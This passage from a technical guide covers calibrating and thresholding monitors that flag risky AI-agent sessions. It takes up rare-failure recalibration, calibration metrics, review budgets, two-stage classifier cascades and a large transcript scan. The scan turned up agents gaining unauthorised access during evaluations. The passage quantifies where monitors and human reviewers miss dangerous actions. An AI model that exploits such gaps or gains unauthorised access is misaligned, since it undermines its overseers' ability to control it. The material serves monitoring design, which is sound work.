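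5. Consider a more flexible map only with hundreds or thousands of failures, and prefer a smooth curve to steps.

The second step matters even when the engineer knows the sampling rate exactly. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) found that when random forests were corrected by formula, their estimates of the base rate still depended on the forest's settings. The second step can use labelled data to correct such errors.

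### Choosing the labelled data

The labelled sessions must be representative of the sessions the company will score. A map fitted to equal numbers of failures and harmless sessions would have an intercept about 6.9 too high, which would undo the correction for the base rate. If reviewers were more likely to label risky sessions, the engineer should weight each session by the inverse of its probability of being selected for labelling.

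Those weights also reduce precision. In the earlier audit, 782 failures gave only about as much precision as 46 from a random sample would. If selection depended only on the score, an unweighted fit of the right form would give correct probabilities and use the labels more efficiently. But real maps are approximations, and an unweighted fit mainly reduces error at the scores that reviewers saw most often. The engineer can fit both versions, and a large difference between them suggests that the map has the wrong form.

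The sessions should also come from users, tasks or time periods that were not in the training data. A monitor that has memorised a customer's scripts will score that customer's sessions with too much confidence, even those left out of the training set. Splitting by customer avoids this. Training on sessions up to June and recalibrating on those from July also tests whether the scores remain reliable over time.

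A map fitted on data independent of the training set can still fail on other tasks. In Shen's experiments, the best temperature for one Qwen model was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions that play on common misconceptions. A company would probably have similar problems if it recalibrated on coding sessions and then applied the map to agents that handle customer emails.

### Wallace and Dahabreh's warning

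*Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) reported that models underestimate the probabilities of rare-class cases even when their overall calibration looks good. The overall measure can hide these errors because it averages over cases that are nearly all non-failures.

Low probabilities for cases that turned out to be failures are not in themselves evidence of miscalibration. Monitor A is perfectly calibrated, yet its average probability over the 1,000 failures is only 0.17. Monitor B averages 0.80 on the same failures but predicts about 200 times too many failures overall. To test calibration, the engineer has to group all sessions, including the harmless ones, by score rather than by outcome.

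Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy combines undersampling with bagging. The engineer draws many balanced samples, trains and calibrates a model on each, and averages their predictions. This recovers some of the information that a single balanced sample leaves out. Of the 500 harmless sessions with mass deletion in the earlier example, one balanced sample includes 0.5 on average, while 50 samples together include about 25. Averaging also makes the predictions depend less on which harmless sessions were drawn.

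Phelps and colleagues later proved that when Platt scaling is used after undersampling, as they say Wallace and Dahabreh did, it matters whether the scaling is applied to raw scores or log-odds. Models calibrated only on balanced samples also need a correction for the real base rate, because averaging them doesn't remove a shift they all share. Carriero and colleagues tested EasyEnsemble, which also bags models trained on undersampled data, and found that models trained without any imbalance correction were at least as well calibrated. Bagging is a reasonable way to make an undersampled model more stable, but the company still has to correct the model's probabilities and check them on real sessions.

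### Evidence on the choice of method

The simulations by Phelps and colleagues come closest to the monitor's base rate. They took a model that had learned the undersampled data perfectly and recalibrated it on 100,000 labelled cases with a base rate of 0.22%, or about 220 failures. The root mean squared error in the final probabilities was 0.00018 for Platt scaling on log-odds, 0.00045 for Platt scaling on raw scores and 0.00082 for isotonic regression.

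More flexible methods did better when the model was overconfident and there were many failures. In those tests, isotonic regression had smaller errors than Platt scaling on log-odds when there were about 11,000 failures or more, but not when there were about 2,000 or fewer. A smooth curve fitted to the log-odds beat isotonic regression at every sample size, so an engineer who needs more than a straight line can use that curve instead of isotonic regression's step function.

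Larger comparisons also favour smooth maps, though they don't focus on rare failures. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For binary classification, the best methods were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and Platt scaling with an added z² term. Binning methods and Platt scaling on raw probabilities often made predictions worse. On the largest group of tests, however, no method consistently improved on the original predictions.

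In Manokhin and Grønhaug's *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases and Platt scaling did so in 50%. Isotonic regression slightly raised it on average. Venn–Abers calibration, which builds on isotonic regression, lowered it in 63% of cases and had fewer very bad results. Several strong models usually did worse after recalibration, perhaps partly because holding back calibration data left less data for training.

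In the churn audit, by contrast, isotonic regression was the best method for four of five models. Customers leaving a telecom company are much more common than serious agent failures, so the steps in the isotonic fit were based on more events. That may not fully explain the result, because in the simulations by Phelps and colleagues, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on log-odds only when the model was also overconfident.

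Results for language models depend on the kind of score. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found little difference between Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression with large fitting sets, but switching to temperature scaling raised the calibration error by up to 0.19. With 200 calibration cases, Shen found similar calibration errors for Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but isotonic regression cut the number of confidence levels from an average of 20 to 5, which leaves a company fewer places to set its threshold.

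*ConformalGuard* (2026) reports that language models used without task-specific training may give only a handful of different scores. If a monitor gives 0.9 to sessions with a 1% risk and to those with a 10% risk, recalibration can't separate them. The company would need a finer score, such as one based on the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

### Uncertainty in each probability

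A calibrated probability is itself an estimate. These are 95% intervals for three of the groups in the 40-failure example:

| Corrected score | True probability | Intercept-only | Platt | Isotonic step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 to 0.00008 | 0.00003 to 0.00014 | 0 to 0.00015 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 to 0.0026 | 0.0013 to 0.0030 | 0.0011 to 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

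The intercept-only intervals are narrow because the method assumes that the slope is exactly 1, and they are too narrow if it isn't. The Platt scaling intervals allow for error in the slope, which matters most at scores far from those where reviewers found most of the failures. The isotonic intervals are calculated as if the steps had been fixed in advance, so they leave out the uncertainty about where the steps belong.

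The engineer can bootstrap to get intervals for Platt scaling. This means drawing 40,000 sessions from the labelled set with replacement, refitting the map, recording the probability for each score, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the probabilities recorded for a score form its interval. If several failures come from the same user or incident, the engineer should resample whole users or incidents instead of sessions. Forty failures from eight incidents may contain little more information than eight independent failures, in which case the standard error of the intercept would be about 0.35 instead of 0.16.

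Bootstrapping can't correct an isotonic estimate that is wrongly zero. The lowest group contains no failures, so every resample of it also contains none, and the bootstrap interval for the isotonic estimate runs from 0 to 0. The figure of 0.00015 in the table comes from an exact binomial calculation.

A Bayesian estimate avoids the zero by starting from a prior belief. Suppose the engineer gives the prior the weight of one failure in 17,900 sessions, which matches the intercept-only estimate of 0.000056. Adding 25,000 sessions without a failure gives one failure in 42,900 sessions, or 0.000023. For Platt scaling, the engineer can use a prior centred on a slope of 1, so a few failures can't change the slope much.

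### When uncertainty should change the threshold

If damage simply adds up across sessions, uncertainty alone is no reason to lower the threshold, because the expected damage depends on the average of the plausible probabilities, not on the upper end of their interval. For the lowest group under Platt scaling, averaging over the uncertainty raises the estimate only slightly, from 0.000065 to about 0.00007.

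Uncertainty near the threshold makes extra reviews attractive. At a threshold of 0.002, the group with a corrected score of 0.001 is almost at break-even. Each $20 review there prevents about $20 of expected damage, so the company gets the labels at almost no net cost. Reviewing a random tenth of that group in every million sessions would take 8,750 reviews and find about 17 more failures, which would narrow the interval where it affects decisions most.

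A lower threshold can also be justified if the company couldn't afford the losses from an error in the calibration map. Such an error affects every session with the same score, so the losses don't average out. For agents that can write to a customer database, a failure costs $200,000 and the threshold is 0.0001. In the lowest group, the Platt estimate implies an expected loss of $13 per session, less than the $20 price of a review, but the upper end of the interval implies $28. By the Platt estimate, reviewing these sessions would cost about $7 more per session than it is expected to save, and the company can decide whether to pay that to insure against the larger loss.

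A company that has promised to keep the failure rate among unreviewed sessions below some limit needs an upper bound on that rate. Shen uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact bound based on the binomial distribution, and makes it stricter to allow for trying several thresholds. In the example, the two lowest groups contain 6 failures in 35,000 labelled sessions, a rate of 0.00017. If the company lets both groups pass without review, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 0.00034 for a threshold chosen in advance and 0.00042 for one chosen from six candidates. Both bounds apply only while new sessions resemble the labelled ones.

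## Checking calibration when almost every case is harmless

After recalibrating the monitor, the company needs to test its probabilities on labelled sessions that were not used for training or recalibration. Many popular measures of calibration average over all cases. When 999 of every 1,000 sessions are harmless, a monitor can score very well on these measures even if it badly misestimates the risk of failure.

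### How common measures hide large errors

Liu's main measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), adds up the errors in the bins:

ECE = Σ (share of sessions in the bin) × |observed failure rate − mean prediction|

An expected calibration error (ECE) can be small in absolute terms but large relative to the base rate. Suppose a monitor gives every session a failure probability of 0.0005 when the base rate is 0.001. All the sessions fall in one bin, so the ECE is only 0.0005, but the monitor underestimates the risk by half. Over a million sessions, the company would plan for 500 failures and get 1,000. Similarly, Liu's ECE of 0.008 for the unaltered yeast data is more than half the base rate of 0.014. Dividing the ECE by the base rate makes such errors easier to see.

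The ECE can also be exactly zero for a badly miscalibrated monitor, because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, a monitor could give Monitor A's high group the correct probability of 0.40, but give the middle group 0.001 instead of 0.02 and the low group 0.00059 instead of 0.00022. The middle and low groups both fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where their probabilities add up to 600, the true number of failures. But 0.001 is below the escalation threshold of 0.002, so the company would no longer review the middle group. It would miss 600 failures instead of 220, and its total cost would rise from $2.6 million to $6.0 million.

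Using bins with equal numbers of sessions helps only a little. With ten such bins, this monitor's ECE is about 0.0007. *TCE* (2023) reports a similar problem on a heavily imbalanced set of web pages. Both kinds of binning gave several models small errors, but a measure based on statistical tests rated none of those models as well calibrated. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) attributes the problem to the majority class dominating the average and proposes a reweighted ECE.

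The Brier score has the same weakness. A constant prediction of 0.001 scores 0.000999, and a constant 0.0005 scores 0.00099925, which is only 0.025% worse. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the score can therefore favour naive systems when events are rare. Log loss is more sensitive, rising by 2.4% when the constant prediction falls from 0.001 to 0.0005.

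### Better measures on one small table

Monitor A is the calibrated monitor from earlier, and Monitor B is the fully balanced one. Monitor C halves Monitor A's odds. Monitor D makes high risks too high and low risks too low, but its probabilities add up to the right total.

| Group | Sessions | Failures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
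| Middle | 19,000 | 380 | 0.02 | 0.953 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Low | 980,000 | 220 | 0.00022 | 0.183 | 0.00011 | 0.000014 |

All four rank the groups in the same order, so their AUC is 0.884. The other measures differ:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.198 | 0.00045 | 0.00064 |
| Observed/expected failures | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −6.91 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
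| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Log loss | 0.0046 | 0.260 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 |
| Brier score | 0.00083 | 0.051 | 0.00086 | 0.00094 |
| Brier score among failures | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the number of failures divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Monitor C's probabilities add up to 552, so its ratio is 1.81. The ratio is below 2 because halving the odds reduces a probability by less than half, for example from 0.40 to 0.25.

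The calibration intercept is the b that intercept-only adjustment would fit to the test sessions, and the calibration slope is the a that Platt scaling on log-odds would fit. Monitor C's intercept of 0.69 means that the true odds are about twice the predicted odds, since e^0.69 ≈ 2. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* reports a similar intercept for a score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In Chiayi City, Taiwan, the score had a slope of 0.90, close to the ideal of 1, but an intercept of 0.71, so the true odds were about twice the predicted odds.

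Monitor D passes the first two checks and fails on the slope. Riley, Archer and colleagues give a real example of each kind of failure in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024). A model of death after a heart attack had an O/E of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. A breast cancer model had a slope of 1.10, with an interval that included 1, but an O/E of 1.27. They recommend reporting both measures with a plot.

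Log loss combines ranking and calibration, so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison. Predicting the base rate for every session would give a log loss of 0.0079. Monitors A and D divide the sessions into the same groups, so the difference between their log losses, 0.0046 and 0.0053, is due entirely to miscalibration.

The Brier score among failures is the average of (1 − p)² over the failures. Wallace and Dahabreh proposed calculating it separately from the score among harmless cases, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that this pair of scores does not depend on the base rate. But overestimating the probability of failure improves the score among failures. Monitor B has the best such score of the four, and a monitor that gave every session a probability of 1 would score perfectly.

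Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, found this on 36 data sets. Ensembles trained on rebalanced data had significantly better Brier scores in the rare class than ensembles trained on the natural distribution, but their reliability plots showed that they overestimated that class's probability. *Probabilistic patient risk profiling with pair-copula constructions* (2025) treats a low Brier score within a class as a sign of good calibration, which overstates what the score shows. The score for failures is useful only alongside the score for harmless sessions, where Monitor B's error is almost 500 times Monitor A's.

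### Reliability plots for rare failures

A reliability plot shows the mean prediction in each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed failure rate on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal. If the axes run from 0 to 1 and the plot is 10 cm wide, the 0.002 threshold is only a fifth of a millimetre from the edge. Log-odds axes spread out these small probabilities. On them, Monitor D's low group is at −11.2 horizontally and −8.4 vertically, well above the diagonal, because the monitor understates the group's risk 16-fold. On ordinary axes, this point would appear to be on the diagonal.

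The bins should hold equal numbers of failures, because the number of failures in a bin determines how precise its observed rate is. If ten bins each held 100,000 of the million sessions, the top bin would contain about 80% of the failures and mix all three groups. With 20 failures per bin, each observed rate is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, and no bin has a rate of zero, which can't be plotted on log-odds axes. Ending each bin at its twentieth failure makes the observed rates about 5% too high on average. The engineer can avoid this bias by setting the boundaries using an earlier sample.

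Riley and colleagues advise against uneven axes because they can hide errors in part of the range. Log-odds axes make a gap such as that between 0.72 and 0.40 look modest, so it is sensible to show an ordinary plot too. Riley and colleagues also object to relying on bins. When they split the heart attack data into ten equal groups, nine had predictions below 0.2, and averaging within the tenth hid the large overestimates at the top of the range. They recommend a smoothed curve, which a company can add once it has enough failures.

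### The region around the threshold

An error in a probability costs money only if it changes a decision. Monitor D's estimate of 0.72 for the high group is far too high, but the company should review those sessions anyway. Its estimate of 0.000014 for the low group is too low, which is harmless when the threshold for review is 0.002. The same error is expensive for agents that can write to a customer database, because their threshold is 0.0001. Low-group sessions with these agents have a true expected loss of $45 each, more than the $20 cost of a review, but Monitor D's estimate implies only $2.80, so the company would skip the review.

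A summary over all sessions is a poor check on the few near the threshold. The company can count failures among sessions with predicted probabilities from half to twice the threshold, here 0.001 to 0.004, and compare the count with the sum of those probabilities. In the earlier sample of 40,000 sessions with 40 failures, only 10 failures fell in this range after recalibration, too few to rule out an error of nearly a factor of two.

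A review near the threshold saves about as much as it costs, so the company can label more of these sessions at little net cost. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat precise estimates near the decision threshold as the minimum for a validation study.

### How many labelled failures a check needs

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the standard error of ln(O/E) as

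√[(1 − φ)/(Nφ)]

where N is the number of labelled cases and φ the base rate. For rare failures, this is again about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, Nφ.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an error by a factor r at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about (2.8/ln r)² failures:

| Error in the total | Failures needed | Random labels at 1 in 1,000 | Cost at $20 each |
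|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 | 16,000 | $320,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 48 | 48,000 | $960,000 |
| 1.25-fold | 158 | 158,000 | $3.2 million |
| 1.1-fold | 864 | 864,000 | $17 million |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers. An exact calculation shows that if a monitor's probabilities add up to 12 failures but the true average is 24, the company will detect the error 82% of the time, so aiming for 20 to 25 failures is safer than aiming for 16. If reviewers oversampled risky sessions, the company should use the effective number of failures, which can be far lower than the number found.

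When a check includes too few failures, finding no significant error does not show that the monitor is well calibrated. If the predicted probabilities add up to 4, reviewers would find 8 or more failures about 5% of the time even with perfect calibration. Finding 8 is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are too low by a factor of two, and no evidence of good calibration. An interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures shows how large the error could be, which is lost if the result is reported only as "no significant miscalibration".

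*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes consistency resampling for measures without a simple formula. To test whether a monitor is calibrated, the engineer resamples the sessions, draws new outcomes using the monitor's own probabilities, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The results show which values a calibrated monitor would produce by chance. For instance, in a random sample of 10,000 sessions, a monitor that correctly gives every session a probability of 0.001 has an average ECE of 0.00025, half the ECE of the monitor that halves every risk.

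Estimating the slope takes fewer failures when the scores are more widely spread. For a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients, Riley and colleagues calculated that a 95% interval 0.3 wide required 408 events. The formula that Sadatsafavi and colleagues use gives only about 23 failures for Monitor A, whose log-odds range from −8.4 to −0.4. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, likewise found that models with better discrimination need fewer events for the slope. But even a precise slope describes only the best straight line, and estimating a curve requires more data. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events for validation and ideally 200 or more. That is a reasonable target for a full check,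 though far fewer failures are enough to catch a gross error.

### Calibration within subgroups

Errors in different subgroups can also cancel out in the total. Suppose 900,000 of the million sessions are in English:

| Language | Sum of probabilities | Failures | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 920 | 840 | 0.91 |
| Other languages | 80 | 160 | 2.00 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

A session in another language with a true risk of 0.003 gets a predicted probability of about 0.0015, so it passes without review. The same can happen to sessions that use a tool that was rare in the training data or a new version of the agent model.

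Random sampling reveals such errors slowly. Of 40,000 random sessions, about 4,000 would be in other languages. The monitor's probabilities for those sessions would add up to 3, but there would be about 6 failures. Even if the monitor were calibrated, 6 or more failures would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Finding 16 failures would require labeling about 10,000 sessions from that group alone. The company therefore can't check every combination of language, tool and version, and should choose in advance the groups where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

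Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups at the 5% level, on average one will look miscalibrated by chance. The company can reduce these false alarms by estimating a separate intercept for each group and pulling the estimates towards the overall intercept, most strongly in groups with few failures.

Lane describes a plot for finding groups that nobody specified in advance. In each bin, it divides the cases by their features into the two groups whose observed rates differ most. A search like this always finds some difference, so the engineer should confirm it on other labelled sessions before changing the monitor.

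### What a rising AUC shows

A higher AUC is evidence of better ranking but not of accurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged. But Monitor A would then escalate only the high group.

Even an improvement in ranking may not change any decisions. Suppose a new version of Monitor A splits the low group into two halves, one with 200 failures and the other with 20. The AUC rises from 0.884 to 0.928. But the riskier half has a failure rate of only 0.0004, so at a threshold of 0.002 the company reviews the same 20,000 sessions and misses the same 220 failures. The new version is useful only for agents with a lower threshold.

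The AUC also depends on the mix of cases. If the company adds a million obviously harmless sessions to the test set, such as automated status checks that score below every failure, the AUC rises to 0.942 even though the monitor hasn't changed. Two monitors' AUCs can therefore be compared only if they are measured on the same sessions.

Measures that depend on a cut-off can be just as misleading. In Liu's experiments, undersampling raised the average F1 from 0.530 to 0.555 while the ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.186. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated an ovarian cancer model that had underestimated risk, log loss and the Brier score improved, but most summary measures of classification got worse.

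### A reporting list

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a general tool for assessing the quality and risk of bias of prediction models. The narrower list below covers what a reviewer needs to judge a monitor's claimed calibration. It starts with the number of labelled failures because a reviewer can't interpret any other figure without it.

| What to report | Warning sign |
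|---|---|
| Number of labelled failures, and the effective number after weighting | Only the number of sessions |
| How sessions entered the test set, with dates and agent versions | Only escalated sessions, or sessions also used for training or recalibration |
| Base rates in training, testing and deployment, with every correction applied | A balanced test set, or an unexplained change in the base rate |
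| How reviewers defined and confirmed failures | No estimate of how many failures they miss or invent |
| O/E, calibration intercept and slope, with 95% intervals | ECE alone, or "no significant miscalibration" |
| Reliability plot on log-odds axes, with failures per bin, and the score distributions of failures and harmless sessions | Most sessions in one bin |
| The escalation threshold, the costs behind it, and O/E from half to twice the threshold | A threshold of 0.5, or no failures near the threshold |
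| O/E for subgroups chosen in advance, including those with too few failures to judge | Only an overall figure |
| Log loss compared with that of a constant base-rate prediction, and AUC on the same sessions | A higher AUC offered as proof of calibration |
| Net benefit at the threshold, compared with reviewing everything and reviewing nothing | No comparison with either simple policy |
| Date of the last check, and the changes that will trigger the next one | A check that predates the current agent model |

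## Escalating cases in AI monitoring

A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless sessions will still send reviewers mostly harmless sessions if failures are rare enough. In a million sessions with 1,000 failures, it flags 900 failures and 9,990 harmless sessions, so its precision (the share of flagged sessions that are failures) is 8%. If only 1 session in 10,000 failed, precision would drop to 0.9%.

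Reviewing escalated cases can be worth the cost even when precision is low. The 10,890 reviews cost about $218,000 and prevent about $9 million of damage. Raising precision to 50% while still catching 900 failures would require cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

Real monitors may do worse than this one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations as features. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model baseline catches 55%. If a monitor caught the company's failures at those rates, only 4% to 5% of the sessions it flagged would be failures.

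### Setting the threshold from a review budget

Many teams can review only a fixed number of sessions. They review the highest-scoring ones first, and the risk of the last session they review becomes their threshold.

To see how this compares with the cost-based threshold of 0.002, suppose the monitor's score follows a bell curve in each class. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the failures' mean is 3.61 higher, which gives 90% detection at 1% false alarms. With reviews at $20 and missed failures at $10,000, the budgets compare as follows:

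| Reviews per million sessions | Failures caught | Precision | Risk of the last session reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 601 | 60% | 21% | $4.0 million |
| 5,000 | 834 | 17% | 2.0% | $1.8 million |
| 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% | 0.65% | $1.2 million |
| 23,900 | 946 | 4.0% | 0.2% | $1.0 million |
| 50,000 | 975 | 1.9% | 0.06% | $1.3 million |

The cheapest policy has a precision of only 4%. A manager who judged the monitor by precision would choose the policy in the first row, which costs four times as much.

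The team can spend a fixed review budget well with only a ranking of cases, but it needs calibrated probabilities to decide how large the budget should be. With 5,000 reviews, one more review costs $20 and prevents about $200 of damage, so the company should pay for more. With 50,000, the last reviews cost more than they save, and the team could use that time for random audits instead.

The two kinds of threshold also respond differently when failures become more common. If failures double, a team that can review only 5,000 sessions still reviews 5,000. Its threshold rises from 2% to 5%, and it misses 369 failures instead of 166. Under the cost-based rule with updated probabilities, the number of reviews would rise from 23,900 to about 37,500.

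Human reviewers may see only a tiny fraction of the traffic. Anthropic's pipeline passes about 50 agent transcripts a week to its researchers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar system that sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, or roughly 46 a week, out of tens of millions of transcripts.

Reviewers also get less careful as the queue grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The researchers replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

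The testers were approving commands while doing other work, so dedicated reviewers should do better. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of failures, each review of a failed session would prevent $1,360 of damage on average, and the threshold would rise from 0.002 to about 0.015. If they caught only 5%, the threshold would be 0.04.

### Adding a second stage

Monitoring systems often save compute by screening every case with a lightweight monitor and sending only suspicious cases to a stronger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 face detector by Viola and Jones, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the image regions without a face.

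Suppose the stronger model costs $1 per session, catches 90% of the failures it reads and flags 5% of the harmless sessions. Humans then review whatever it flags. For a session with failure probability p, the expected costs are:

- $10,000 × p for letting it pass;
- $2 + $1,017 × p for sending it to the stronger model, including the human reviews and missed failures that follow;
- $20 for sending it straight to a human.

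Expected loss is lowest when sessions with p below about 0.0002 pass, those between 0.0002 and 0.018 go to the stronger model, and those above 0.018 go straight to a human. The first stage can therefore escalate sessions at a much lower probability than a monitor that sends them directly to people.

These thresholds depend on how the stronger model performs on the sessions it receives. If it flags 20% of the harmless sessions that look suspicious enough to reach it, the lower threshold rises to about 0.0006. An error rate measured on random sessions would be misleadingly low, because most of them are easy.

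### Errors that two stages share

Suppose each stage, tested separately on random sessions, catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions. The first stage passes on 900 failures and 9,990 harmless sessions, so the base rate at the second stage is 8.3% instead of 0.1%. What a second flag means depends on whether the stages make the same mistakes:

| | Reach the second stage | Flagged again if errors are unrelated | Flagged again if errors are related |
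|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 810 | 855 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,990 | 100 | 1,998 |
| Share that are failures | 8.3% | 89% | 30% |

In the last column, whatever led the first monitor to flag a harmless session often leads the second to flag it too. Testing the two monitors separately would give the same results in both columns. A second-stage probability calibrated on random sessions would be 8.3% for a flagged session, which is too low. Updating it for the higher base rate as if the errors were unrelated gives 89%, which is too high. To get the correct figure of 30%, the company has to label sessions that reached the second stage and calibrate on those.

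Running both monitors on every case also gives less protection when their errors are related. If the errors were unrelated, only 10 of the 1,000 failures would get past both monitors, compared with 55 in the related case.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed this pattern. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught about 15% of the blocked commands but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier allowed, so they added little protection where the classifier failed.

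The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. The first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The whole pipeline wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones.

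If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would receive about 85,800 actions per million, 1.1% of them dangerous. It would clear 95% of the harmless ones but also 11% of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

In older cascades, engineers often trained each later stage on the cases the previous stage had passed to it, as *Learning Tree-Structured Detection Cascades for Heterogeneous Networks of Embedded Devices* (2016) describes. This fits the later stage to the cases it receives. But if someone changes the first stage or its threshold, the later stage receives a different mix of cases and needs recalibrating.

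Another option is to combine both scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange, and a fine-tuned language model checks the suspicious ones. For those, the final log-odds are 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the language model's. Two external classifiers' scores were more correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with an external classifier's, which helps explain why combining the probe with the language model worked best.

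A weighted average like this can improve the ranking without giving a calibrated probability. If both scores are 1% and the base rate is 0.1%, the average is 1%, but the correct probability would be about 9% if the two scores were independent evidence. An engineer can learn how much each score should count by fitting a logistic regression to labelled cases, with the log-odds of both scores as features.

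### From actions to sessions

Agent monitors often score each action, while the company decides which sessions to review. Suppose a session has 200 actions, each with a 0.1% risk of being a failure. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. But all 200 risks might depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the user authorised the task. Then the actions are either all failures or all harmless, and the session's risk is 0.1%.

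The session's risk is at least the highest action risk, 0.1%, and at most the sum of the action risks, 20%. The 0.2% threshold is inside that range, so the action scores alone can't determine whether to escalate.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false alarm in 10% of harmless sessions with 25 checked actions and in 63% of those with 250. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually does little harm because the agent tries another approach. The system involves a person only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, a company that uses the system, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, but the share that need a person may be much lower.

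The company should therefore calibrate a score for the whole session. The engineer could fit a small logistic regression on labelled sessions, with the highest action score, the number of high scores and the session's length as inputs. Checking short and long sessions separately would show whether the model overstates the risk of long ones.

A related problem is that Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges but need a probe that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two training exchanges begin identically, and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary log loss pushes the probe towards 0.5 during the shared opening, which is the right forecast of whether the exchange will become harmful. Cunningham and colleagues want to know whether harm has already appeared, so they weight the loss towards the positions where the probe's score is highest. They also average the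 log-odds over 16 tokens (pieces of words) to smooth out brief spikes. Both changes improved detection, but the resulting score is no longer a forecast of whether the exchange will become harmful.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Some failures are so rare that even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and reported the three incidents of unauthorised access described earlier. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of evaluations with internet access. Anthropic staff found the incident in August, after noticing the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside research organisation.

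Anthropic reported in September that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents, which involved seven evaluation runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

There was about one incident per 120 million transcripts scanned, and one per 2.3 million that reached the second stage. Even if the second stage had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless transcripts, people would have had to read about 920 false alarms to find the seven real runs.

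The base rate also depends heavily on the population. The rate among the cybersecurity evaluations, 1 in 47,000, is about 2,500 times the rate in the wider scan, so probabilities calibrated on those evaluations would be far too high for ordinary transcripts.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that no others remain. A scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, and all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. The scan could also miss harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as an agent deleting other people's jobs on an internal cluster.

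A random audit of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag would be too large to be practical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten incidents remain among these 472 million transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 122 million of them without finding an incident. For failures this rare, targeted searches and limits on what agents can do are more practical than estimating a probability for each session.

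### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

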